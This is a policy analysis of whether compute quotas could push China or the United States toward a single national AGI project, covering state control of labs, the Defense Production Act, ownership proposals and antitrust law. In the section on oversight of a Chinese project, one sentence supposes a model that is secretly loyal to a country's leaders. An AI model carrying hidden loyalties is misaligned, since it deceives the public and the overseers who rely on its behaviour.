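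Song-Chun Zhu, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, came closest to asking for a national AGI project. In March 2023 he proposed to one of China's annual political meetings that the country treat AGI as a successor to "Two Bombs, One Satellite", its Cold War program for nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'* covered his proposal and another for a Chinese version of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI.

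But in an interview summarized in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), Zhu criticized the American focus on models that need vast amounts of data and compute. He wanted China to explore several paths at once, including models of human thinking and methods that learn from little data, rather than put its chips into one enormous model. He would concentrate political priority and funding but keep the research varied, much as the Manhattan Project did with its methods of making bomb material.

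Of all these speakers, only Robin Li clearly wanted fewer model developers, and he wanted several of them, not one.

### Competing labs that publish their work

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the Chinese arrangement "managed pluralism" and explains it with an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The government's part includes providing power plants, data centers, trained researchers and guaranteed demand for Chinese chips, while companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai compete with one another.

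New competitors are still arriving. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, reports that three big companies from other parts of the tech industry, which he compares to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, have started developing their own models. But Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, describes a technology sector that relies heavily on state-backed investment. That money gives officials influence over many companies, though the companies remain separate.

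Chinese labs avoid some duplication by publishing model weights and detailed technical reports. For example, DeepSeek developed a less compute-intensive way for a model to select which parts of a long text to attend to, and Z.ai adopted it. Publication spread the idea much as internal sharing would have in a merged lab.

This is evidence against the worry that labs with limited compute will keep their good ideas secret. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, argued in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on China's new five-year plan that when compute is scarce, it is rational to give models away and compete on efficiency. Companies trying to catch up also have less to lose by publishing than a leader does. Chinese labs might stop sharing their work if one of them took the lead, or if a cap made every algorithmic advantage more valuable.

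The government could also end it. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, lab leaders reported no official pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Other reports, however, indicated that Beijing was considering limits on exporting the most advanced models. In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026).

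### Is there a secret or planned AGI project?

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gave some of the clearest evidence against a single Chinese project in testimony to a US House committee in April. He said Chinese policymakers aren't trying to build AGI and instead want a general-purpose technology that will improve factories, hospitals, research and government services. The State Council, China's cabinet, had set out that aim in its 2025 policy *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*.

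China also has a practical reason not to stake everything on AGI. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage in a contest determined by compute. He noted that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

The five-year plan, which runs to 2030, does encourage people to explore paths toward *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI or simply "general-purpose AI". Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, noted in DigiChina's forum that the government's 2026 work report left the term out. She took this to mean Beijing considers AGI a worthwhile research goal but not an urgent one. In the same forum, Sun wrote that the state isn't directing companies to build specific models.

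Some evidence supports the other side. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was still pursuing AGI (Jiang 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described a route to AGI through AI that acts in the physical world and learns from the results (ChinaTalk, *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*). Under the five-year plan, officials are also exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters, which a national project would need.

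City governments are involved too. CSET has described AGI initiatives in Wuhan, where the computing centers were due to reach 30 exaflops in 2025. If that figure is for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it equals roughly 30,000 H100 chips, under 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of that year. The initiatives show that Chinese officials take AGI seriously, but a city program this small looks like one of several experiments.

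*An anon asks the question*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, presented both cases as a debate between a believer and a skeptic. It concluded that the skeptic had the better argument, because there was no centralized push and no clear sign that senior officials expected AGI soon. The believer's best evidence was DeepSeek's success, which had brought more official attention and money.

A secret project is possible, but it would have to take many chips from companies that already complain of shortages, and somebody would probably notice. The likelier mistake is to assume that Chinese leaders still think as they did in the spring, because Chan's testimony and the five-year plan both came before AI's mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026. If the leaders changed their minds, China could act quickly. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, observed in DigiChina's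 forum that China's hierarchical system can align laws, approvals and local experiments faster than a democracy once it decides that an industry is strategic.

China does have something like a Manhattan Project, but for chips. Chan makes this comparison when describing China's effort to build nearly every part of the semiconductor supply chain at home. Huawei coordinates the chip factories and equipment makers, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the lithography machine that China can't import. This work fits Li and Yu's description of the old whole-nation projects fairly well, because it has a clear goal and an organization in charge.

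### A chip shortage that works like a quota

Chinese labs can't simply order more chips when they run short. Foreign suppliers may not sell them the best chips, and Chinese factories must make advanced chips with older equipment that yields fewer good ones. Over a year or so, giving a chip to one Chinese lab therefore often means another lab goes without. Kendra Schaefer, of Trivium China, wrote in DigiChina's forum that scattered data centers were competing for the same limited pool of chips.

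On paper, pooling compute could close much of the gap between Chinese and American models. Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American ones. If efficiency improves 10× a year, merging five equal labs would give each of them access to five times as much compute, equivalent to about eight months of efficiency gains. None of the officials quoted above made this argument.

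The shortage limits Chinese labs less strictly than a legal cap would. Chan lists smuggled chips, compute rented abroad and distillation (training a model on a better model's outputs) as likely reasons that Chinese labs have stayed close to the leaders. Domestic supply is also growing. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. Even on the generous assumption that each chip matches an H100, the total would be about what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. Under a treaty quota, however, Huawei's chips would count the same as Nvidia's, so a better domestic industry wouldn't raise the limit.

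In June 2026 the planning agency was reportedly drafting a plan for a nationwide network of data centers costing about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026). The full report, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, adds that discussions were at an early stage and that at least 80% of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traced the figure to January 2025 and called it "peanuts". The spending would average about $60 billion a year, or 8% of what the largest American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026.

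Nothing in the reported plan requires companies that share these data centers to develop models together. Companies can share chips and still make competing products, as they do when they share a power grid. The network would send work to underused machines, and the five-year plan includes leasing compute and lowering its cost for smaller companies. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) presented the network in September as a cornerstone of future infrastructure. It is unclear how the network would connect to the data centers of Alibaba and Tencent, whose own spending is separate.

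But shared hardware can make labs more alike. Sun wrote that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips because public contracts more or less required it. If every Chinese lab designs for the same few chips, they could all run into the same limitation, as both German reactor groups did when heavy water ran short. A state-run network would also make a later merger easier, since its operators could put one developer's jobs at the front of every queue.

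### The Chinese merger in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, China responds to its chip shortage by merging its AI efforts. By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its best company, the fictional DeepCent, is around six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain. China's leader has long been wary of a big AI push, but party hawks convince him he can no longer ignore the race.

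| | *AI 2027*, in mid-2026 | Events in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | The state starts nationalizing AI research, and within a year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent | The labs are still separate companies, and DeepSeek's founder kept control of it in a June funding round |
| Existing compute | Almost half works for the collective | Technology companies, state firms and local governments hold it separately |
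| New chips | More than 80% go to a development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant | Planners are designing a network of hubs across the country |
| Research | The government sets up a system for companies to share what they learn | Many labs publish their methods voluntarily |
| Distance from the US | About six months | "Several months or more", in Chan's estimate |

The scenario described the shortage and the American lead quite well, but not the Chinese government's response. In it, Chinese leaders come to believe that AGI will decide the contest. China's actual leaders have mostly talked about factories, services and self-reliance. They could still reach the same conclusion, so the scenario may only have been early.

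Even in the scenario, a merger wouldn't have given China the lead. The collective has half of China's compute, or about 6% of the world total. Taking over the other half would gain it less than four months of progress if efficiency improves 10× a year, and it would still have much less compute than OpenBrain, which has about 20% of the world total before its own merger. China catches up more by stealing OpenBrain's model weights.

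### Who would check a Chinese project

The American debate is largely about who outside a project could restrain it, whether a supervising department, an independent board or rival labs.

Xi's April remarks on oversight, by contrast, were about how the state can control AI and the companies that make it. He warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for faster lawmaking, monitoring of the technology, early warnings and emergency response. The Xinhua summary includes nothing about how anyone outside the leadership would restrain the leadership's own use of AI. Li and Yu note that the party's 2022 congress paired the new whole-nation system with a call to improve the Central Committee's unified leadership of science and technology. Under that system, the same body would both direct a national project and check it.

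Having several labs is therefore a weaker safeguard in China than in the United States. A Chinese lab could still find an accidental flaw in a competitor's model and report it. But if a lab discovered that a model was secretly loyal to the country's leaders, it would have no independent court or legislature to report it to.

### Each side's picture of the other

American supporters of a national effort regularly cite China. The commission that called for a Manhattan Project-like program wanted to reach AGI first. According to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, one aim of the Trump administration's Genesis Mission is to restore the American lead over China. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo program as a model because it involved more of society, but they also consider American leadership in AGI vital. These proposals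 are based on China's ambition and don't depend on a merger of Chinese labs, which hasn't happened.

Some Chinese scholars describe American projects as more centralized than they are. Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote in April 2025 that Stargate would combine the strength of government, companies and research institutes to speed up AGI and secure American dominance. The president announced Stargate at the White House, but it is a private venture to build data centers for OpenAI. Fudan University's *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (2026) describes Genesis as an attempt to build a unified national platform for AI research. Genesis connects federal laboratories and data but leaves the AI companies separate.

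Even so, in a study commissioned by China's science ministry, Li and Yang didn't recommend a Chinese merger in response. They recommended more research funding, closer cooperation between companies and universities, and support for diverse kinds of innovation.

Each country already responds to an exaggerated picture of the other's unity, though neither is using a merger of the other's labs as a reason to merge its own. A real merger in either country would make that picture much harder to correct, and inspectors who counted only chips wouldn't notice the merger. To avoid suspicion of secret mergers under an agreed cap, the two governments would also have to disclose who receives each part of their quotas.

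## Pressure to nationalize US labs in 2026

The United States hasn't merged its labs either, but in 2026 its government gained more control over them. Writers sometimes call this "soft" nationalization, meaning that the state directs a company through contracts, licenses or orders without owning it. By the summer, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump were also talking about public ownership of shares in the labs.

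### A contract dispute and an export order

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using the company's models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept this language. Officials warned that if Anthropic refused, they might declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to use its software anyway, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

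The law professor Alan Rozenshtein found these threats hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a risk to the military and the other that its models were essential to national defense. His *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) also explains the law in detail. By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Act, Lawfare reported. Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its tools (Business Today, *Trump vs Anthropic*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

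Other leading labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. Because there were several labs, Anthropic could refuse the terms and stay in business, and the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's competitors. The director of a single national project would have found it much harder to refuse.

The government went further in June. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release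 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The government kept Anthropic's best products off the market for nearly three weeks without owning any of the company. But it still had no direct say over how much compute Anthropic could use to train its next model, a power that a quota would add.

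### Public shares in private labs

State ownership had some support inside the industry. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI might have been better as a government project. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Altman had also been privately pitching officials on a government stake in AI companies.

On June 2, Bernie Sanders proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in shares instead of cash. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to Americans, and give them votes and seats on the companies' boards. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He said of Sanders that on economics "we have certain things that aren't that far apart", as quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's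 *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that Trump's administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies. But Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of government and corporations.

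In July, OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in the company, worth about $42.6 billion. Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give up the same share, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). The offer was probably at least partly an attempt to defuse political pressure, which is how press reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) describe it. Techdirt compares Trump's interest to demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone.

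Trump told TIME in late September that he would not nationalize the frontier labs. When the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake in the company. In December the administration was still dealing with the labs as separate companies, each of which had agreed to hire outside auditors.

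None of these share plans would pool compute, but Sanders's plan could make pooling easier later. If the public fund held half the votes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, it could probably merge them with little support from other shareholders. A 5% stake would give the government much less power over a merger, unless it also controlled something else the companies needed.

### What the Defense Production Act can command

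Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilize industry for war. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have since turned it into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Title I of the Act contains the powers that Hegseth was probably threatening to use.

One of these powers is priority, which lets the president order a company to fill defense contracts before any others. The military might then get access to the same AI model as everybody else, but sooner. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.

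The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Presidents have otherwise barely used the power since the 1950s, so its limits are uncertain.

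Allocation is the power that matters most for a national project, because a president could try to use it to send the country's chips to one lab. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes two findings required to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that defense needs can't be met in another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A national quota would make scarcity easy to show, because the law itself would make compute scarce. The second finding would be harder to defend if the project's main purpose were to carry out a safety agreement.

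The Act gives the government no obvious way to take ownership of the labs. Its original version let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In *AI 2027*, the president uses the Act to close five companies' AGI projects and sell most of their compute to the leading company. The Act's allocation power might cover moving the compute, but closing the projects or forcing companies to sell their chips would probably require another law.

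Lawyers also disagree about what the Act could make an AI company do. The Biden administration had already used it to make developers report on their training and safety tests, so Anthropic would struggle to argue that it doesn't cover AI at all. But those reporting rules required much less of the company than Hegseth's demand would have.

If the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to supply its model without the contractual limits on weapons and surveillance, officials could say they wanted the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell the model without those limits to anyone, and federal regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favors the government. An order to retrain the model without its safeguards would look much more like an order for a new product,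 and might also violate the company's right to free speech.

By the same reasoning, a president could pool chips more easily than research teams, because a chip that runs one lab's experiments can often run another's. But ordering OpenAI to help build Anthropic's next model would mean demanding a service OpenAI doesn't normally provide, and researchers who objected could resign.

A permanent project would also need a more durable legal basis. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, and Congress had let them lapse briefly in the autumn of 2025. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend them to 2031, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. The bill would restrict use of the Act's first title to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, and would limit control of a material's civilian distribution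 to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days. A project that got its chips through such control might have to give them back after about 18 months.

The government may not need to win any of these arguments in court. A company that ignores an order under the Act risks criminal penalties, so even a legally doubtful threat can make it negotiate. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to this use of the law. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren says Congress didn't pass the Act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies".

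### Two arguments for public ownership

In August, security expert Bruce Schneier and his coauthor Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies become government agencies if investors abandoned them. They argue that the labs may never make lasting profits, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months, and compete with free models that are only slightly behind. They also argue that the public would lose something if the labs disappeared, because their products are useful and their staff are talented.

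Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The data centers would operate like a water or electric utility, under local or regional ownership and strict rules about fees. The public would decide how much training was worth its cost, instead of companies running ever larger "dueling training runs". That would resemble a quota, although Schneier and Sanders are more concerned with waste and democratic control than with slowing AI.

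The financial premise fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Lichtenberg reported in June that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, while Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter, with annualized revenue near $47 billion. If only OpenAI failed, the plan would produce one public lab competing with several private ones.

A reader of Schneier's blog objected that the current administration would use public AI companies for authoritarian control. The February dispute makes that a serious objection. The Pentagon had just tried to remove a private company's restrictions on mass surveillance, and the managers of a public agency would have less freedom to resist. Congressional oversight would help only if Congress were willing to confront the president.

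The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to nationalize the AI labs without waiting for them to fail. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs control. Some readers of the October column thought he wanted a bailout, partly because France paid owners heavily when it nationalized industries in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he replied that the owners should get nothing. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty and believes the Defense Production Act can be "the lever of victory".

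That seems unlikely as the law stands. The Act no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Constitution requires fair payment when the government takes private property. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could pass a new law to take over the labs, but the government would still have to pay for them. A threat to use the Act might push a lab to accept state supervision or hand over some shares, which is much less than Ackerman wants.

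### Two arguments against it

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalization, his term for equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He argues that people discover which products and technologies work through competition, and that a government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. If AI makes some people very rich or causes harm, he would rather use broad taxes and general regulations.

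Thierer's argument is much like Richard Nelson's case for trying several approaches in parallel, but Thierer adds that officials are bad at choosing among them. South Korea's experience partly supports him, since the startup that its science ministry turned down in 2025 built the contest's highest-scoring model a year later. But under a quota, officials couldn't leave the choice entirely to investors and customers. Letting labs buy and sell quota would restore part of the market, though someone would still have to decide who could own quota and how much.

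The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which also favors free markets, argues that a government that buys a small stake in a company and shares in its profits will inevitably try to direct it, especially if the government is also the company's regulator, customer and military partner. "Inevitably" is too strong, because a shareholder can be passive, but the institute is right to worry about the mixture of roles. The Pentagon, as a customer, and the Commerce Department, as a regulator, both put pressure on Anthropic. If the government also held a stake in OpenAI, it would gain financially when one of Anthropic's competitors did well.

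### Private ownership with one lab or several

The labs could merge and still stay private. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the company or companies that build AGI. The host country would regulate these companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom, who also co-developed the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, is neutral about whether there should be one company or several.

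In the single-company version, the host government could subsidize one publicly traded firm, restrict its rivals' access to advanced chips, let the firm buy those rivals, and license only that firm to develop AGI. A country under a cap could apply this model by giving its whole quota to one private company, which would create a national project in almost every respect except ownership.

Bostrom argues that even stock ownership would be spread more widely than ownership of an American state project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for stock ownership worldwide is roughly 0.90 to 0.92. For a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, it would be about 0.96.

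The difference is small, and it is more about profits than control. Bostrom suggests share classes with different voting power, for example 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the other 99% carried one each, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Founders who held those shares could run the company almost alone, regardless of who received the dividends.

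Bostrom also wants to make the company hard to seize. Wealthy and powerful shareholders in many countries would have a personal reason to defend it, and some of its data centers would be abroad. Several foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys that let them jointly switch off its American data centers if the United States broke its promises. A quota would weaken most of these protections, because a government could cut the company's compute instead of seizing it. Investors would need a guaranteed share of the quota as well as protection for their property. The agreement would also need a rule on whether a foreign data center counts toward the host country's quota or America's.

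Most people in this debate want to change who owns or benefits from the labs. They aren't asking for the single project that Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024.

| Who | Who should own the labs | How many developers |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | Half public, half private | Several |
| Trump | Private owners, perhaps with a public stake | Several |
| Schneier and Sanders | The public, if OpenAI and Anthropic fail as businesses | Two public labs, perhaps with private ones alongside |
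| Ackerman | The public, with no payment to the present owners | The argument is about ownership |
| R Street Institute and Competitive Enterprise Institute | Private owners | Several competitors |
| Bostrom | Shareholders worldwide | One or several |

### Would a quota lead to nationalization?

A quota might still produce a single national project that few of these people want, because whoever allocates the quota largely decides which labs survive. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after they disagreed about contract terms, which is further evidence that an American government will use its power over a lab in an unrelated dispute. A president who controlled the quota would probably sometimes use it in the same way.

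The next part of the argument is more speculative. A lab that lost much of its quota could run into serious financial trouble, because it might still have to pay for chips it could no longer use. Its investors and suppliers might then ask for a government rescue or a merger with a lab that still had quota. The government could demand shares in return for a rescue, and later find it convenient to combine the companies it partly owned.

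No American lab has gone through this. South Korea's contest is only weak evidence, because the teams its ministry dropped could carry on outside it.

A quota could also make the surviving labs richer. If demand for AI kept growing while compute stayed fixed, they could charge more for access and wouldn't need rescuing. The pressure for public ownership would then come from voters who resented those profits. Auctioning the quota would let the government collect some of the profits without owning shares in the labs.

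If the government owned part of one lab, it would profit from giving that lab more quota. Equal stakes in every lab, as Altman reportedly suggested, would remove that incentive. But the government would then profit when the labs competed less and charged more, which might make a merger more tempting.

There is also good evidence that rationing doesn't have to end in state ownership. During the Korean War, the American government rationed aluminum and copper without taking ownership of every company that used them. It also allocates radio frequencies today, and private companies still run the phone networks. A quota on frontier compute would almost certainly bring soft nationalization, since labs would depend on an official allocation, but full nationalization would require further decisions by Congress and the president.

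The law could make those decisions less likely by limiting the allocator's discretion. It could require the allocator to publish each lab's share and the formula behind it, so that a politically motivated cut would be easy to see. It could also limit how quickly shares change. If the allocator could cut a lab's share by at most a tenth each year, halving it would take seven years. With efficiency improving 10× a year, losing a tenth of its compute would set a lab back by less than three weeks. But newcomers could then get at most a tenth of the total quota each year, and a reckless lab would keep most of its compute unless the law had a separate procedure for safety violations.

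An independent agency could apply the formula, with fixed terms for its members and a right of appeal to the courts. Its independence would need strong protection, since Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025. Congress could bar the agency and the officials who appoint its members from managing any public shares in the labs. It could also require a separate vote before the government bought a controlling stake or merged two quota holders, so that a series of rescues couldn't turn into a national project.

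## Antitrust law and the pooling of quota

Labs could also combine without waiting for the government, by merging or by agreeing how much compute each will use. American antitrust law restricts both, and in September 2026 it became an obstacle to a much milder proposal for labs to slow down together.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They seek an injunction and treble damages, which are three times any loss they can prove.

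The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown on September 12, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also cite the July open letter in which lab employees acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

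*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down by itself and object only to companies doing it collectively. They argue that a collective slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less, but they don't say the safety fears are fake.

None of the four companies immediately responded to requests for comment. The case appears to be at an early stage, and the court will probably have to decide first whether the complaint describes an agreement. Chief executives can praise the same essay without agreeing to do anything. Lehane's statement is better evidence for the plaintiffs, although the labs may have been discussing only safety methods. By the plaintiffs' own account, Anthropic's later decision to delay pretraining its next model would be legal if Anthropic made it alone.

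Another group of ChatGPT users brought an antitrust suit against Microsoft, partly over the deal that made OpenAI use only Microsoft's cloud for compute. A federal judge in California dismissed that part of the case, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

### Whether safety talks need a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. In his essay, he asked the government to mediate between the labs "or at least enable" their discussions by issuing a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's reply as a sign that they went ahead anyway.

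The Trump administration was unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion. By October the labs were reportedly seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", according to the headline of a Law360 article, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

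Some evidence suggests that fear of antitrust law prevents useful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, as testifying that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify foreign labs that train on their models' outputs, and had not discussed how to stop them. But the article's writers helped shape a bill on the subject, and labs, which might not want to cooperate anyway, have an obvious interest in blaming the law. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

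In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts whether competitors who agree to slow AI for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One respondent warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives. The answers were anonymous and the Chamber gave no count, so they are useful for their arguments but are weak evidence of what antitrust experts as a whole think.

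Guidance could come as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. These letters often take months, though, and as Just Security points out, a federal agency's opinion doesn't prevent private lawsuits, such as the September one, or protect companies from claims under state law.

This debate is mostly about slowing down. A waiver for safety conversations wouldn't allow labs to combine their quotas, which raises bigger legal problems.

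### Merging the labs

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company to buy another company or its assets if the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition" or to tend to create a monopoly. Companies have to report large deals in advance so that the Justice Department or the FTC can challenge them. Even if both agencies allow a merger, state governments and injured private parties can still sue, so a president who wanted one project couldn't guarantee a merger by telling federal lawyers not to challenge it.

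The agencies measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add the results, so a market split equally among five labs has an index of 5 × 20², or 2,000. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares.

| Arrangement | Index |
|---|---|
| Five equal labs | 2,000 |
| Two of the five merge | 2,800 |
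| Two equal labs | 5,000 |
| One project | 10,000 |

Under the 2023 merger guidelines, which the Trump administration kept in 2025, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. If five labs had equal market shares, the first merger between two of them would be presumed harmful on both grounds, since it would raise the index by 800 points to 2,800 and create a company with 40% of the market. Merging all five would add 8,000 points.

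The result is similar with real shares. The index is about 2,220 based on Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that the five largest American developers had at the end of 2025. Even a merger of the two smallest, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, would add about 320.

But compute isn't necessarily the right measure. Courts define a market by the products customers could switch to, which might include open or foreign models. If the five labs each had 16% of that wider market and ten smaller developers each had 2%, the index would start at 1,320, and a merger of two big labs would raise it to 1,832, only just over the threshold. However, a quota would make compute a better guide to future competition than sales are. In a 1974 case about coal companies, the Supreme Court looked past recent sales to each company's uncommitted reserves. A lab with many subscribers but little quota would be in a similar position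 to a coal company with few uncommitted reserves.

The companies could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that pooling would let them train a better model than any of them could alone. The guidelines would require them to prove that the benefits are real, that they couldn't get them without merging, and that competition wouldn't suffer. A lab that had lost most of its quota might qualify as a failing firm if it was close to collapse, couldn't reorganize, and had looked for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. That defense might justify one merger, but it wouldn't justify combining five healthy labs.

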